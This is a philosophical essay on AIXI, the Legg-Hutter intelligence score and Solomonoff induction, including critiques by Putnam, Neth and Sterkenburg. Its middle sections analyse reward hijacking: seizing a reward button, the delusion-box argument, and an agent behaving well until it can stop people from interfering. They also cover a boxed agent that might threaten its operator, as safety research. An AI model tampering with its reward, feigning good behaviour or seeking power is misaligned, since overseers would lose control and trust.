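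The embeddedness objection is right about AIXI as Hutter first defined it. But the repaired agents still weigh programs by length, update by Bayes's rule and maximise expected reward, so most of the original theory survives. The Legg-Hutter score would need a deeper change than an added term, because it takes an agent with a fixed policy and varies the environment around it, and no environment in the sum can damage the policy. A score for embedded agents would have to range over universes that contain the agent.

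Reflective AIXI is part of its universe but still has unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main and serious limitation. A comment under *Embedded World-Models*, a post about agents that are smaller than the world they model, argues that no theory of this type could do better. Under ideals such as Solomonoff's, an agent should search through all practical strategies and follow the best, but any agent that somebody builds is just one of those strategies. Whatever model averaging it can do already happens inside that strategy, and the ideal adds only what no real agent can do. The commenter makes the same objection to logical induction, a theory of reasoning by an agent with limited computing time. Another reader replies that exhaustive search is equally impossible in chess, yet searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest makes a decent program. Even if this reply succeeds,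 it concerns how to build a good agent, so someone who agrees with Wang that intelligence consists in coping with scarcity has the same reason to reject the repaired ideals as to reject AIXI.

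## The view that the models are useful without capturing the concept

Some researchers use AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score without claiming that either captures what people mean by intelligence. They can prove something about AIXI, and learn from the proof, without first settling whether intelligence consists in coping with scarcity, as Wang believes. The model has to be precise enough to reason about, and it has to resemble real systems in the respects the reasoning depends on, as closely as the intended conclusion requires.

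### The endpoint of a scale

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the models this way to discuss how AI might develop beyond the human level. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do. The report's rough illustration is that an ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

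These descriptions are loose, but Genewein and colleagues think that is acceptable because the Legg-Hutter score comes in degrees. If intelligence is a continuum, one can discuss how machines might move along it without exact boundaries for AGI and ASI, as long as the gap between the two is large. AIXI is the far end of the continuum. They call their use of the score "not literal" and don't calculate it for any system. They use it to think formally about what happens when we judge systems on larger and larger classes of tasks.

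This claim is much weaker than Legg and Hutter's 2007 claim, though the report still cites their argument that the score covers many informal notions of intelligence. The report is also more flexible about which tasks count. Genewein and colleagues suggest tasks of "current and future human interest" for readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad. One could give all other tasks less weight or exclude them, though excluding them would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. Either change would bring the score closer to LeCun's idea that what matters is being good at important things.

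The models also help correct an easy mistake, which is to compare AIXI directly with a particular chatbot. The chatbot has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, while AIXI is a learning algorithm that has not yet received any data. AIXI could not be expected to name the capital of Mongolia if asked in its first cycle. It should instead be compared with a model's architecture and training algorithm together, based on average performance over a whole lifetime of learning. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one must first give AIXI the same training data.

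Even then, a more specialised algorithm may do better on a given benchmark. AIXI is certain to outperform such algorithms only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones. The corrected comparison partly answers Chollet's complaint that the score rewards preparation, because both learners now have the same experience, though their designers may still have built in different amounts of knowledge.

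Genewein and colleagues think we can reduce uncertainty about ASI by extrapolating from today's systems, though future ones may be very different, or by working down from the theoretical limit. They concede that the theory has not been the main influence on modern AI. They also concede that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours, and that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately show how to build a modern combustion engine, and think engineers may build ASI before anyone unifies the theory with practice.

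### Why analyse a machine that nobody can run?

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that research on making future AI safe needs a well-defined algorithm to stand in for that AI. "Future AI is an informal concept", so nobody can prove anything about it, and without a substitute, they say, all design and analysis would be hand-waving. The algorithm may be hopelessly slow, because its purpose is to give researchers something to prove results about. They point out that nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, before minimax, the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best.

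Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also uses a chess example in *Unbounded analysis*, a defence of studying programs that would need an impossibly large computer. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must contain a hidden person because no arrangement of gears could play chess. He reasoned that a machine can do algebra because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. The Turk did contain a hidden person, but Poe was wrong that gears could not play chess.

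In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every legal continuation to the end of the game. The search is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No computer could finish it, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Deep Blue needed new ideas too, such as a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. But Shannon's program showed that a mechanical procedure could choose chess moves, which Poe had failed to see. Yudkowsky thinks Poe would have learned more from Shannon's outline than from Deep Blue's code. Someone who can't say how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about the problem itself, and practical details may only hide the confusion.

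Yudkowsky gives three further reasons. First, a formal specification makes it harder to evade an unwelcome consequence. When people pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. Yudkowsky calls AIXI's arrival a watershed for research on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals we want them to have. Second, more capable systems may be less idiosyncratic. Early chess programs had odd habits that came from their particular algorithms, while the best modern ones seem to human onlookers simply to make good moves. Third, the small programs that researchers can run today are often poor demonstrations of problems that would arise only in much more advanced systems. This last reason is dated, and a comment beneath the article notes that "current" AI there means the AI of a decade ago.

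Yudkowsky also warns against assuming away the part of a problem that made it hard. His example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. The agent could check what the successor would do by simulating it exactly, but this requires the agent to be larger than its successor, so the solution works only when the successor is weaker. It leaves out the case of interest, in which the agent has to trust a successor it cannot fully predict. Another mistake is to put the difficulty into a term that nobody knows how to calculate, for instance by adding "the value of any damage to the agent's own hardware" to a formula. Since no one can run the program, errors that a test would have exposed may go unnoticed.

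Wang objects, in effect, that AIXI assumes away the hard part by assuming unlimited computing power. He is right if we want to know how a mind decides what to pay attention to, but the assumption is much less damaging if we want to know what an agent would do to get more reward. The usefulness of an idealisation therefore has to be judged separately for each question.

### Upper bounds

An ideal system can set an upper bound on real ones without closely resembling them. A perfect heat engine limits what a car engine can do, even though the two work differently. Similarly, AIXI can limit the performance of systems that work nothing like it, provided that the theorem covers those systems and their tasks are among its computable environments.

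However, AIXI's limit applies to a weighted average, and it says almost nothing about any single task. Since the score adds up contributions that are never negative, an agent's contribution from one environment $\mu$ cannot exceed its total score, and its total score cannot exceed AIXI's:

$$2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}\;\le\;\Upsilon(\pi)\;\le\;\Upsilon(\text{AIXI}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V^{\pi}_{\mu}\;\le\;2^{K(\mu)}\,\Upsilon(\text{AIXI})$$

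If the environment takes 30 bits to describe, the factor $2^{K(\mu)}$ is about a billion. Because rewards never exceed 1, the inequality rules out nothing unless AIXI's score is below a billionth. A chess program may beat AIXI at chess, and the theorem does not limit by how much.

Thermodynamics provides a more informative benchmark than AIXI does. A heat engine that works between 550°C and 27°C can turn at most about 64% of the heat it absorbs into work, and an engineer can compare that figure with the actual plant's efficiency. The Legg-Hutter score gives no such figure, because nobody can calculate AIXI's value. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that some choices of reference machine make AIXI misbehave drastically, so "the best possible agent" means the best relative to a particular machine.

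The limit is more meaningful for prediction. Solomonoff induction makes the fewest errors on average across all computable environments, so it indicates how much any learner could learn from a given amount of data. Genewein and colleagues use it to argue that even an ASI would have limits. They list other limits from physics, logic and the theory of computation, and admit that it is hard to work out from these whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate. The upper bound is therefore little help in forecasting what advanced AI will do, though it does rule out omniscience.

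### Counterexamples and proofs of possibility

A single counterexample refutes a claim about all intelligent agents, however impractical the example is. The two sides can agree that the example is intelligent without defining intelligence, as long as they both accept some sufficient condition that it meets.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) to be an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, which is roughly that an agent with almost any goal will by default seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward in the current one. BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, but the episode ends if the operator leaves the room, and its rewards are already fixed by the time the operator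 is outside. Gaining power outside the room therefore does not increase BoMAI's reward for that episode.

The agent learns partly by letting a human mentor take over for some episodes, and it does this more often when it expects to learn more from those episodes. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent's reward falls short of the mentor's by more than any given margin only finitely many times. So in the long run it does about as well as the mentor, or better, at whatever task the rewards represent.

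The proof that BoMAI will not seek power needs an extra assumption. BoMAI might come to believe a false model of the world in which events outside the room affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that any such model that also predicts accurately uses more memory than a correct one, and they give BoMAI a prior that penalises memory use. With a severe enough penalty, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models can be as close to 1 as the designer likes. They looked at programs that had scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks and found that memory use grew with the size of the environment, but they present this only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

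If the assumption holds, BoMAI refutes the claim that every generally intelligent agent seeks power. It does not refute the claims that many people worry about, which are that most such agents would seek power, or that the ones companies are likely to build would. The result also covers only the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument that BoMAI would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They also discuss ways it could misbehave inside the room, such as persuading the operator with a wrong answer or threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They think the operator could defeat such a threat by doing nothing after leaving.

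### Recipes for design

Of AIXI's possible uses, serving as a recipe for building machines depends most on practical results and least on what "intelligence" means. If engineers built excellent machines by following AIXI's equation, few of them would care whether it defined intelligence. But an approximation would have to keep the ideal's strengths while using a feasible amount of computing power, and a theorem about infinite computing power does not guarantee that this is possible. Programs that approximate AIXI by brute force do improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, they need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

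Large language models offer a more promising connection. Developers train such a model to predict the next piece of text, and the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. This penalty is also the length of the shortest code for recording that piece, given the model's predictions. If the model gave the right word a probability of 1/2, recording the word takes one bit, and if it gave the word 1/16, four bits. A model that predicts well is therefore a good compressor, and Solomonoff induction is the ideal case of compression by short programs. Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing training on internet text as an approximation of Solomonoff induction with limited resources. They also cite recent theoretical work which finds that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. On this view, the remaining step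 is to add planning and search, as developers do when they build agents on top of language models.

They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. The resemblance may also be partly hindsight. The theory has not been the main influence on how developers build models, so it has so far done more to explain why an existing method might work than to provide one. Hutter hoped for more in 2012, when he called AIXI a gold standard that practical programs should aim for. Researchers have built small approximations of AIXI that learn simple games, but a program can learn those games well without following AIXI's equation.

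### A stand-in for future systems: reward hijacking

To serve as the stand-in that Cohen and colleagues call for, AIXI only has to share with a real system the features that a proof relies on. The best-known example is reward hijacking, also called wireheading after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a human overseer who presses a reward button whenever AIXI does something good. The overseer hopes that AIXI will work out what people want. But AIXI gets more reward if it controls the button itself, so it will use its intelligence to take control of it.

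In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the argument more exact with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own observations, including its reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out the steps. Let the highest possible reward per cycle be 1, which is what the agent gets by using the box. Let $r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone, with $r<1$, and let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the box's existence. Then

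$$v_{\text{use}}\ge P,\qquad v_{\text{not}}\le rP+(1-P)$$

The first inequality holds because the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box is real and at worst nothing if it isn't. The second holds because an agent that ignores the box gets at most the full reward of 1 if there is no box. Using the box is certainly better once $P$ exceeds $1/(2-r)$. If $r=0.8$, for example, the threshold is about 0.83. At $P=0.9$, using the box is then worth at least 0.9, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.82. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent can bring $P$ as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, so it will eventually choose the box.

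The simplicity weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ does not appear in these inequalities. Ring and Orseau treat AIXI as one case of a reward-maximising agent, and their reasoning does not depend on its particular prior, so a reader could reject the Legg-Hutter score as a definition and still accept every step. The argument does require the agent to explore enough to discover the box, which an AIXI with a badly chosen reference machine may not do.

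*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, shows the outcome in a small grid world where one tile lets the agent change its sensors so that they always report the largest reward the program can handle, about $10^{16}$. For an agent that maximises reward, going to that tile is the rational choice "almost by definition". The demonstration illustrates the problem vividly but adds little evidence, because the programmers included the tile and made sure that nothing else could give as much reward.

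The argument is more useful than these simple cases suggest, because even experts' intuitions about AIXI have differed. In 2012 Hutter guessed that a robot running AIXI would probably not hack its reward system. He compared this to taking drugs and reasoned that the robot would die and lose its long-term reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's paper. In 2020 he and his co-authors wrote that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to intervene in its own reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains how concern for the future can lead to the second conclusion. An agent that expects to hijack its reward has a strong reason to stay alive and keep the computer supplied with electricity and spare parts. It might therefore behave well until it is strong enough to stop people from interfering.

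Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, add that an idealised agent cannot learn from experience that hijacking the reward signal is not what we intended. Suppose we send the agent a large reward when something in the world pleases us. Its observations fit both the hypothesis that the goal is the thing that pleased us and the hypothesis that the goal is the reward signal itself. If the agent tampers with the signal and receives a high reward, the second hypothesis predicts this result, so no observation can refute it.

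A formal model also helps identify which feature of an agent leads it to hijack its reward. *Embedded Agency* considers building the reward-giving device into the agent as a sealed box, but an agent that understands its situation would still want control of the box. The problem goes away if the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and uses the current box to evaluate that prediction, because a plan to tamper with the box then gets a low value. This design is called an observation-utility agent. Such an agent can still learn what it should value, but it can't treat its standard of value as a black box. Ring and Orseau likewise argue that an agent which seeks knowledge instead of reward would not consistently choose the delusion box. High intelligence alone therefore does not cause the hijacking.

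### The premise that connects the ideal agent to real ones

The argument concerns agents that predict how much reward each plan will bring and choose the plan with the highest prediction. It applies to a real system only if the system chooses plans in this way, or closely enough, and can find and carry out a way to tamper with its reward signal.

The second part seems easier to defend. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that people readily see how such exploits would increase reward, and finds no principled reason why an advanced system designed to maximise reward could not see this too. Real reward signals are also physical, such as a number in a computer's memory, so there is something to tamper with. A company could try to make the number hard to reach, though this is less reassuring the more capable the system is.

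The first part is more doubtful, because training a system with reward is different from building one that aims at reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows that a simple agent may just learn to associate high rewards with actions that satisfy people's goals. It applies its argument about tampering to an agent that "takes reward maximization seriously" and understands the world well. A system trained by reward could become very capable and still aim at something else, just as a person may know that heroin would feel wonderful and refuse it because of what it would do to their life.

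Defenders of the argument can reply that it doesn't matter whether a system wants reward for its own sake or for some other purpose. If it consistently picks whatever it expects to bring more reward, even in unfamiliar situations, it will tamper when it expects tampering to bring more reward. That is correct, but it leaves open whether training produces systems that behave so consistently. Ring and Orseau's inequalities don't address this question, because they assume an agent that already maximises reward.

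Cohen and his co-authors also state their conclusion conditionally. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions, and whether laws could prevent anyone from deploying agents that satisfy them. Designers can learn from the idealised argument which properties are dangerous in combination. But someone has to examine a particular system to find out whether it has those properties, for example by giving it an unfamiliar opportunity to change its own reward and seeing whether it does so.

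## Whether Solomonoff induction explains learning without assuming it

AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to learn about its environment, so the case for AIXI depends partly on how good a theory of learning Solomonoff induction is. In the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi suggest that Solomonoff induction "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction (quoted in Sterkenburg). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, think one can argue that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved".

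In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume raised the problem of induction by asking what entitles us to draw conclusions about things we have not observed from things we have. The sun has risen every day so far, but we can suppose without contradiction that it won't rise tomorrow, so logic alone cannot justify expecting it to. Nor can we justify expecting the future to resemble the past by pointing out that this has worked well until now, because that argument infers future success from past success, which is the kind of inference Hume asked us to justify. An equation for how evidence should change our predictions may formalise induction, but to solve Hume's problem we would also need a reason to expect the predictions to come true.

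### What the theorems prove

The central result compares a mixture with the individual predictors in it. After every bit, we penalize each predictor by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that bit, the same penalty developers use to train language models. A predictor's total penalty on a sequence $x$ is $-\log_2 \mu_i(x)$, because the probabilities of successive bits multiply and logarithms turn products into sums.

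The mixture's probability for $x$ is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x)=\sum_j w_j\,\mu_j(x)\;\ge\; w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\;\le\;-\log_2\mu_i(x)\;-\;\log_2 w_i$$

The mixture's regret, the number of bits it loses beyond what predictor $i$ loses, is therefore at most $-\log_2 w_i$, however long the sequence is. If a predictor has a weight of 1/1024, the regret is at most 10 bits. If that predictor loses 300,000 bits over a sequence of length one million, the mixture loses at most 300,010. With Solomonoff's weights of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the regret relative to predictor $\mu$ is at most its complexity, $K(\mu)$.

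If predictor $i$ is always certain and always right, it loses nothing, so the bound limits the mixture's total loss to 10 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do this at most ten times, even if the sequence never ends.

The inequality holds on any sequence, even one that no program could generate, so it requires no assumption about where the data come from. But it only limits how far the mixture falls behind its competitors. If the competitors all do badly, the mixture may do badly too. Sterkenburg likens this to an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can guarantee that induction will succeed but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does.

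Proving that the predictions approach the truth does require an assumption about the data. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the data, his predictor's expected total error has an upper bound of the same form, $-\log_2 w$, where $w$ is the weight of the true process. So its predictions converge to the true probabilities fairly fast. Sterkenburg calls this convergence "reliability", and calls doing about as well as any competitor "optimality".

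### The argument for Occam's razor

Li and Vitányi write that "compression is almost always the best strategy" for predictors like Solomonoff's. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, finds an argument of this kind suggested in many writings on the subject and sets it out in steps:

1. Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, because they give more probability to the continuation that makes the whole sequence more compressible.
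2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. Therefore predictors that favour simplicity in this way are reliable in essentially every case.

Scientists often prefer simple theories because they are easier to use, but it is hard to say why a simple theory should be more likely to be true. If this argument worked, it would be a remarkable achievement, because it would seem to supply the reason with a proof.

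Sterkenburg's objection begins with the words "in essentially every case", which turn out to mean "whenever a computable process generates the data". He then rewrites the first step, using the theorem that feeding random programs to universal machines produces the same predictors as mixing computable hypotheses with positive weights. In a Bayesian mixture, the hypotheses with positive weight are the patterns that the user assumes the world might follow. So the steps become:

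1. Solomonoff's predictors assume that the process behind the data is computable.
2. Predictors that assume this are reliable if the process is computable.

The argument no longer depends on simplicity. The regret bound did not depend on it either, since the proof requires only that the weight $w_i$ be positive. Suppose one pattern takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 30. With Solomonoff's weights, the regret is at most 10 bits for the simple pattern and at most 30 for the complex one. Swapping the weights swaps these bounds, and the mixture still learns both patterns. Favouring the simple pattern helps if the world is more likely to follow it, but an argument for Occam's razor was supposed to establish that the world is more likely to follow simple patterns.

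The weights must have a finite sum, as in the Legg-Hutter score, so a defender can reply that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. But the weights don't have to start declining until the hypotheses are a billion bits long, so the finite sum gives us no reason to prefer a 10-bit pattern to a 30-bit one.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that even the link between probability and program length depends on how one describes the predictors. The usual construction feeds flips of a fair coin to the reference machine, so all programs of the same length are equally likely. If we instead use a biased coin that lands on 1 two-thirds of the time, a program of ten 1s is 1,024 times as likely as a program of ten 0s, though both are ten bits long. Yet across all suitable universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same family of predictors as the fair one. These predictors all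 leave some weight on every computable hypothesis, and this makes them reliable.

### Where the circle lies

Solomonoff induction is provably reliable if the data are computable, and the proof is not circular. The argument becomes circular when someone drops that condition and credits the reliability to simplicity. A preference for short programs then seems to explain the success, but the proof only shows that a method that assumes computable data succeeds when the data are computable.

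The convergence theorem also guarantees only that serious errors eventually become rare. It gives no date by which this will have happened, and Hume was asking about tomorrow as well as the distant future. Computability doesn't guarantee that nature is uniform. "The sun rises every day until the end of 2050 and never again" is a computable pattern, so it has a positive weight. However many sunrises we have seen, infinitely many hypotheses fit them all but differ on the next one, and only the weights favour one prediction over another.

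Rathmanner and Hutter have a good reply to the charge that the theory assumes too much. They compare induction with deduction, where mathematicians start from axioms and apply rules of inference. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a short list of axioms, is universal because all of mathematics can be formulated within it. Solomonoff's prior plays the same role in induction, and Bayes's rule is the rule of inference. We accept proofs in arithmetic even though the axioms are unproved, and it may be unreasonable to hold induction to a higher standard.

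The comparison makes the theory look more respectable, but the theory still starts from an assumption, so the comparison does not answer Hume. It is also imperfect, because changing the reference machine may change the prediction for the next bit, whereas 7 is prime in every standard set theory.

In his 2016 paper, Sterkenburg sees little ground for assuming that nature is computable, because computability concerns what we can calculate and not what can happen. He finds it more natural to treat computability as a limit on us. Nature may be incomputable, but any prediction method that people could design must be one we can calculate, at least approximately. The regret bound guarantees that a mixture of all such methods would do nearly as well as the best of them on any sequence. Solomonoff's predictor would then be the best we could do, whatever the world is like. This is the most promising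 defence of the theory, but it works only if the mixture is itself a method we could use.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam set two conditions for a universal method, that it learn every computable pattern and that it be computable itself, and his argument shows that no method can meet both. For example, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is computable, but it can't learn every computable pattern. If there have been $k$ ones among $n$ bits, the rule gives the next bit a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being a 1. We can build a sequence that it predicts badly by writing 0 whenever it gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and writing 1 otherwise. At the start the rule gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so we write 0. The probability falls to 1/3, so we write 1. It returns to 2/4, so we write 0, and then it drops to 2/5, so we write 1. The sequence alternates between 0 and 1 for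 ever. This pattern is easy to see, but Laplace's rule only counts ones and zeros, and it never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half.

The same recipe works against any computable predictor $p$, and a program can follow it by running $p$ at each step. On the resulting sequence, $p$ loses at least one bit per step, while a predictor that uses the program loses nothing. The gap between them grows without limit, so no fixed regret bound can hold. $p$ therefore gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Adding the missing pattern to $p$ produces another computable predictor, and the recipe then generates a new sequence on which that predictor fails in the same way.

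Solomonoff's mixture over all computable predictors is nearly as good as each of them, but it is not computable. It therefore isn't one of the methods people could design, so it can't be defended as the best we can do.

### Levin's way out

Mathematicians had already found a way around a similar difficulty with functions. No program can list all the programs that calculate a number from a number and always finish, and no others. If one could, we could define a function that takes the number $i$, runs the $i$-th program on it and adds 1. This function would be computable but would differ from every function on the list. The difficulty disappears if we also allow programs that may run forever. A program can list all of these, and the argument above fails because the $i$-th program may never produce a number to add 1 to.

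Levin did the same for probabilities by allowing programs that may stop printing. His distributions are therefore "semi-measures", whose probabilities for a next 0 and a next 1 may add up to less than one. They are also "semi-computable", which means a program can approximate them from below. This class contains its own universal mixtures, so Levin's version of Solomonoff's predictor seems to belong to the class and still compete with all its other members.

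Sterkenburg argues that this escape fails because we predict with conditional probabilities, which are not semi-computable. Suppose a program could approximate from below the predictor's probability that the next bit is a 1. We could then write 1s until the estimate rises above one half. This must eventually happen, because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern, which the predictor learns. An estimate from below is never too high, so the predictor's actual probability is then also above one half. We now write a 0, return to writing 1s until the estimate is above one half again, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, yet infinitely often the predictor gives more than half the probability to the wrong bit. Since the predictor is supposed to converge on every computable sequence, no such program can exist.

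The predictions are therefore only limit-computable. One might then count every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. But Putnam's original recipe, applied at this level, shows that no limit-computable predictor is universal for that wider class, and Sterkenburg says that the same happens at each higher level. (AIXI is further out of reach. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, prove that it is not even limit-computable, although there are limit-computable agents that come within any chosen margin of its performance.)

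The same problem arises in practice, because anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor must eventually stop refining the estimate and announce a forecast. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the estimates and the rule form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, we can approximate the predictor but still cannot use it to make forecasts.

Defenders could say that Levin's version is the best available compromise, since it is nearly computable and nearly as general as one could want. Sterkenburg replies that one could just as easily say it fails both conditions. Defenders could instead drop the demand for computability and rely on the convergence theorem alone. But then they don't need semi-measures, because the plain mixture over computable distributions, though also incomputable, converges too, and its probabilities add up to one.

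Levin's semi-measures have a further problem. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, recalls that a person whose probabilities break the usual laws will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a predictor gives 0.4 to a next 0 and 0.5 to a next 1. If it sold a ticket worth \$1 on each outcome at those prices, it would collect 90 cents and pay out a dollar whichever bit came. The loss is guaranteed unless the sequence can end there. One can rescale the probabilities to add up to one, but the rescaled version isn't semi-computable either.

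### Ten zeros and a gruesome machine

So far it has not mattered which reference machine we use, because the theorems hold for all of them. It matters a great deal for the next prediction. Neth asks what should follow a sequence that begins

0000000000

After ten zeros, most people would predict another 0. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever takes two short lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then only ones needs a counter and takes several lines. Solomonoff induction therefore seems to predict a 0 too if programs are written in Python. But Python's designers could have made "ten zeros, then ones" a basic command, which would have given that pattern the shorter program. Neth calls a universal machine of this kind "gruesome", and on a suitably gruesome machine Solomonoff induction predicts a 1.

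Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if we observe them before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. We can't dismiss "grue" because its definition is longer, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". In Solomonoff induction, which hypothesis is simpler depends on which operations the reference machine treats as basic, so simplicity doesn't give an objective way to choose between them.

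Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the differences between universal machines' predictions disappear with enough data. Any universal machine can imitate any other, so each Solomonoff prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. If two machines can imitate each other with programs of at most 100 bits, the total losses of their predictors never differ by more than 100 bits. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, their predictions also converge with probability 1. Even a gruesome machine's predictions improve with data. If its prior gives "zeros for ever" a weight of $2^{-20}$, then on a sequence of zeros it can give the next 0 a probability of one half or less at most twenty times.

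This reply is correct within its limits, and it shows why the choice of reference machine matters much less for passive prediction than for action, where one early mistake can be irreversible. But the theory does not require the weight to be $2^{-20}$ rather than $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. For any finite sequence, some universal machine has a very short program that produces it. Because we only ever have finite data, a guarantee about the limit does not establish whether 0 is the more reasonable prediction after ten zeros, or even after ten million.

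Solomonoff long considered the dependence on a reference machine a serious flaw and looked for a machine that would be free of arbitrariness. In his later writings, as Sterkenburg recounts, he accepted the choice of machine as an inevitable and subjective part of a person's prior information. This position is defensible and close to ordinary subjective Bayesianism, which allows people to start from different priors, but accepting it means giving up the hope that a single prior could serve everyone.

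### Neth's dilemma

Advocates can thus answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that different Solomonoff priors converge. They can answer the charge of incomputability by saying that we can use approximations, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time and using the shortest found so far. Neth argues that these two answers are incompatible.

A usable approximation of Solomonoff induction must be computable, and by Putnam's argument it assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Another approximation may assign probability zero to a different one. The theorem that guarantees convergence requires both priors to assign probability zero to the same events. If they don't, the theorem doesn't apply, and the two predictors may differ forever.

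Neth mentions the simple case of a predictor that treats every bit as the flip of a fair coin. It can't learn the sequence of all zeros, because it keeps giving the next 0 a probability of one half. Suppose a second predictor divides its initial weight equally between the fair coin and "zeros for ever". After ten zeros, it gives another 0 a probability of about 0.9995, and more zeros bring it closer to certainty while the first predictor stays at one half. The fair coin is a very crude approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and time limit. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have proved a more general result, which Neth uses. If one prior gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving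 the two towards complete disagreement.

One could require all acceptable approximations to exclude the same computable patterns. They would then converge, but they would rule out those patterns before seeing any data, and the theory was meant to avoid such assumptions. A referee suggested to Neth that a person's real probabilities may be Solomonoff's, and the approximations only tools for calculating and reporting them, in which case it wouldn't matter whether the approximations converge. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem, but doubts that a brain or a computer can have an incomputable prior. It seems plausible that a physical system can represent and act on only computable probabilities.

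The dilemma removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that sensible approximations will disagree in practice. Suppose an approximation mixes all programs of up to a thousand bits that need at most a million steps for each prediction. By the regret bound, it learns every pattern that one of these programs predicts with certainty. Any pattern it fails to learn must therefore take a longer program or more steps to predict. A defender might accept that limit, but the method then assumes that short, fast programs can predict the world's patterns, which is a stronger assumption than computability. This supports Sterkenburg's conclusion that every learner we can build makes restrictive assumptions, and that it is better to examine them than to look for a universal method.

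### Prediction and explanation

Even a predictor with none of these problems might lack part of what we mean by learning. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that we can rephrase any inductive problem as predicting how a sequence continues. "Will the next raven be black?" already has this form, and we can also rephrase sorting pictures into categories this way. A historian's question about the past counts as prediction too if the answer is not yet known. They agree that people find models of the world satisfying, but say that from "a purely utilitarian point of view" only the predictions matter, because those are what we need for our decisions. Solomonoff similarly liked that one of Carnap's methods went straight from data to probabilities without considering theories or explanations.

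In ordinary speech, learning often includes finding out why something happens. A harbour master with a good tide table can predict high water without knowing that the moon affects it. A student who learns about gravity has learned something about tides that is not in the table, even if her forecasts for this harbour are no better. An advocate of Solomonoff induction would answer that the difference appears in other predictions, since only the student can say something about tides on a planet with two moons. A short program for gravity also covers tides, eclipses and falling apples together, so it would gain weight as the data became more varied. This is a strong answer, but the predictor would still never accept the explanation as the student does, because it would keep averaging over every program that fits the data.

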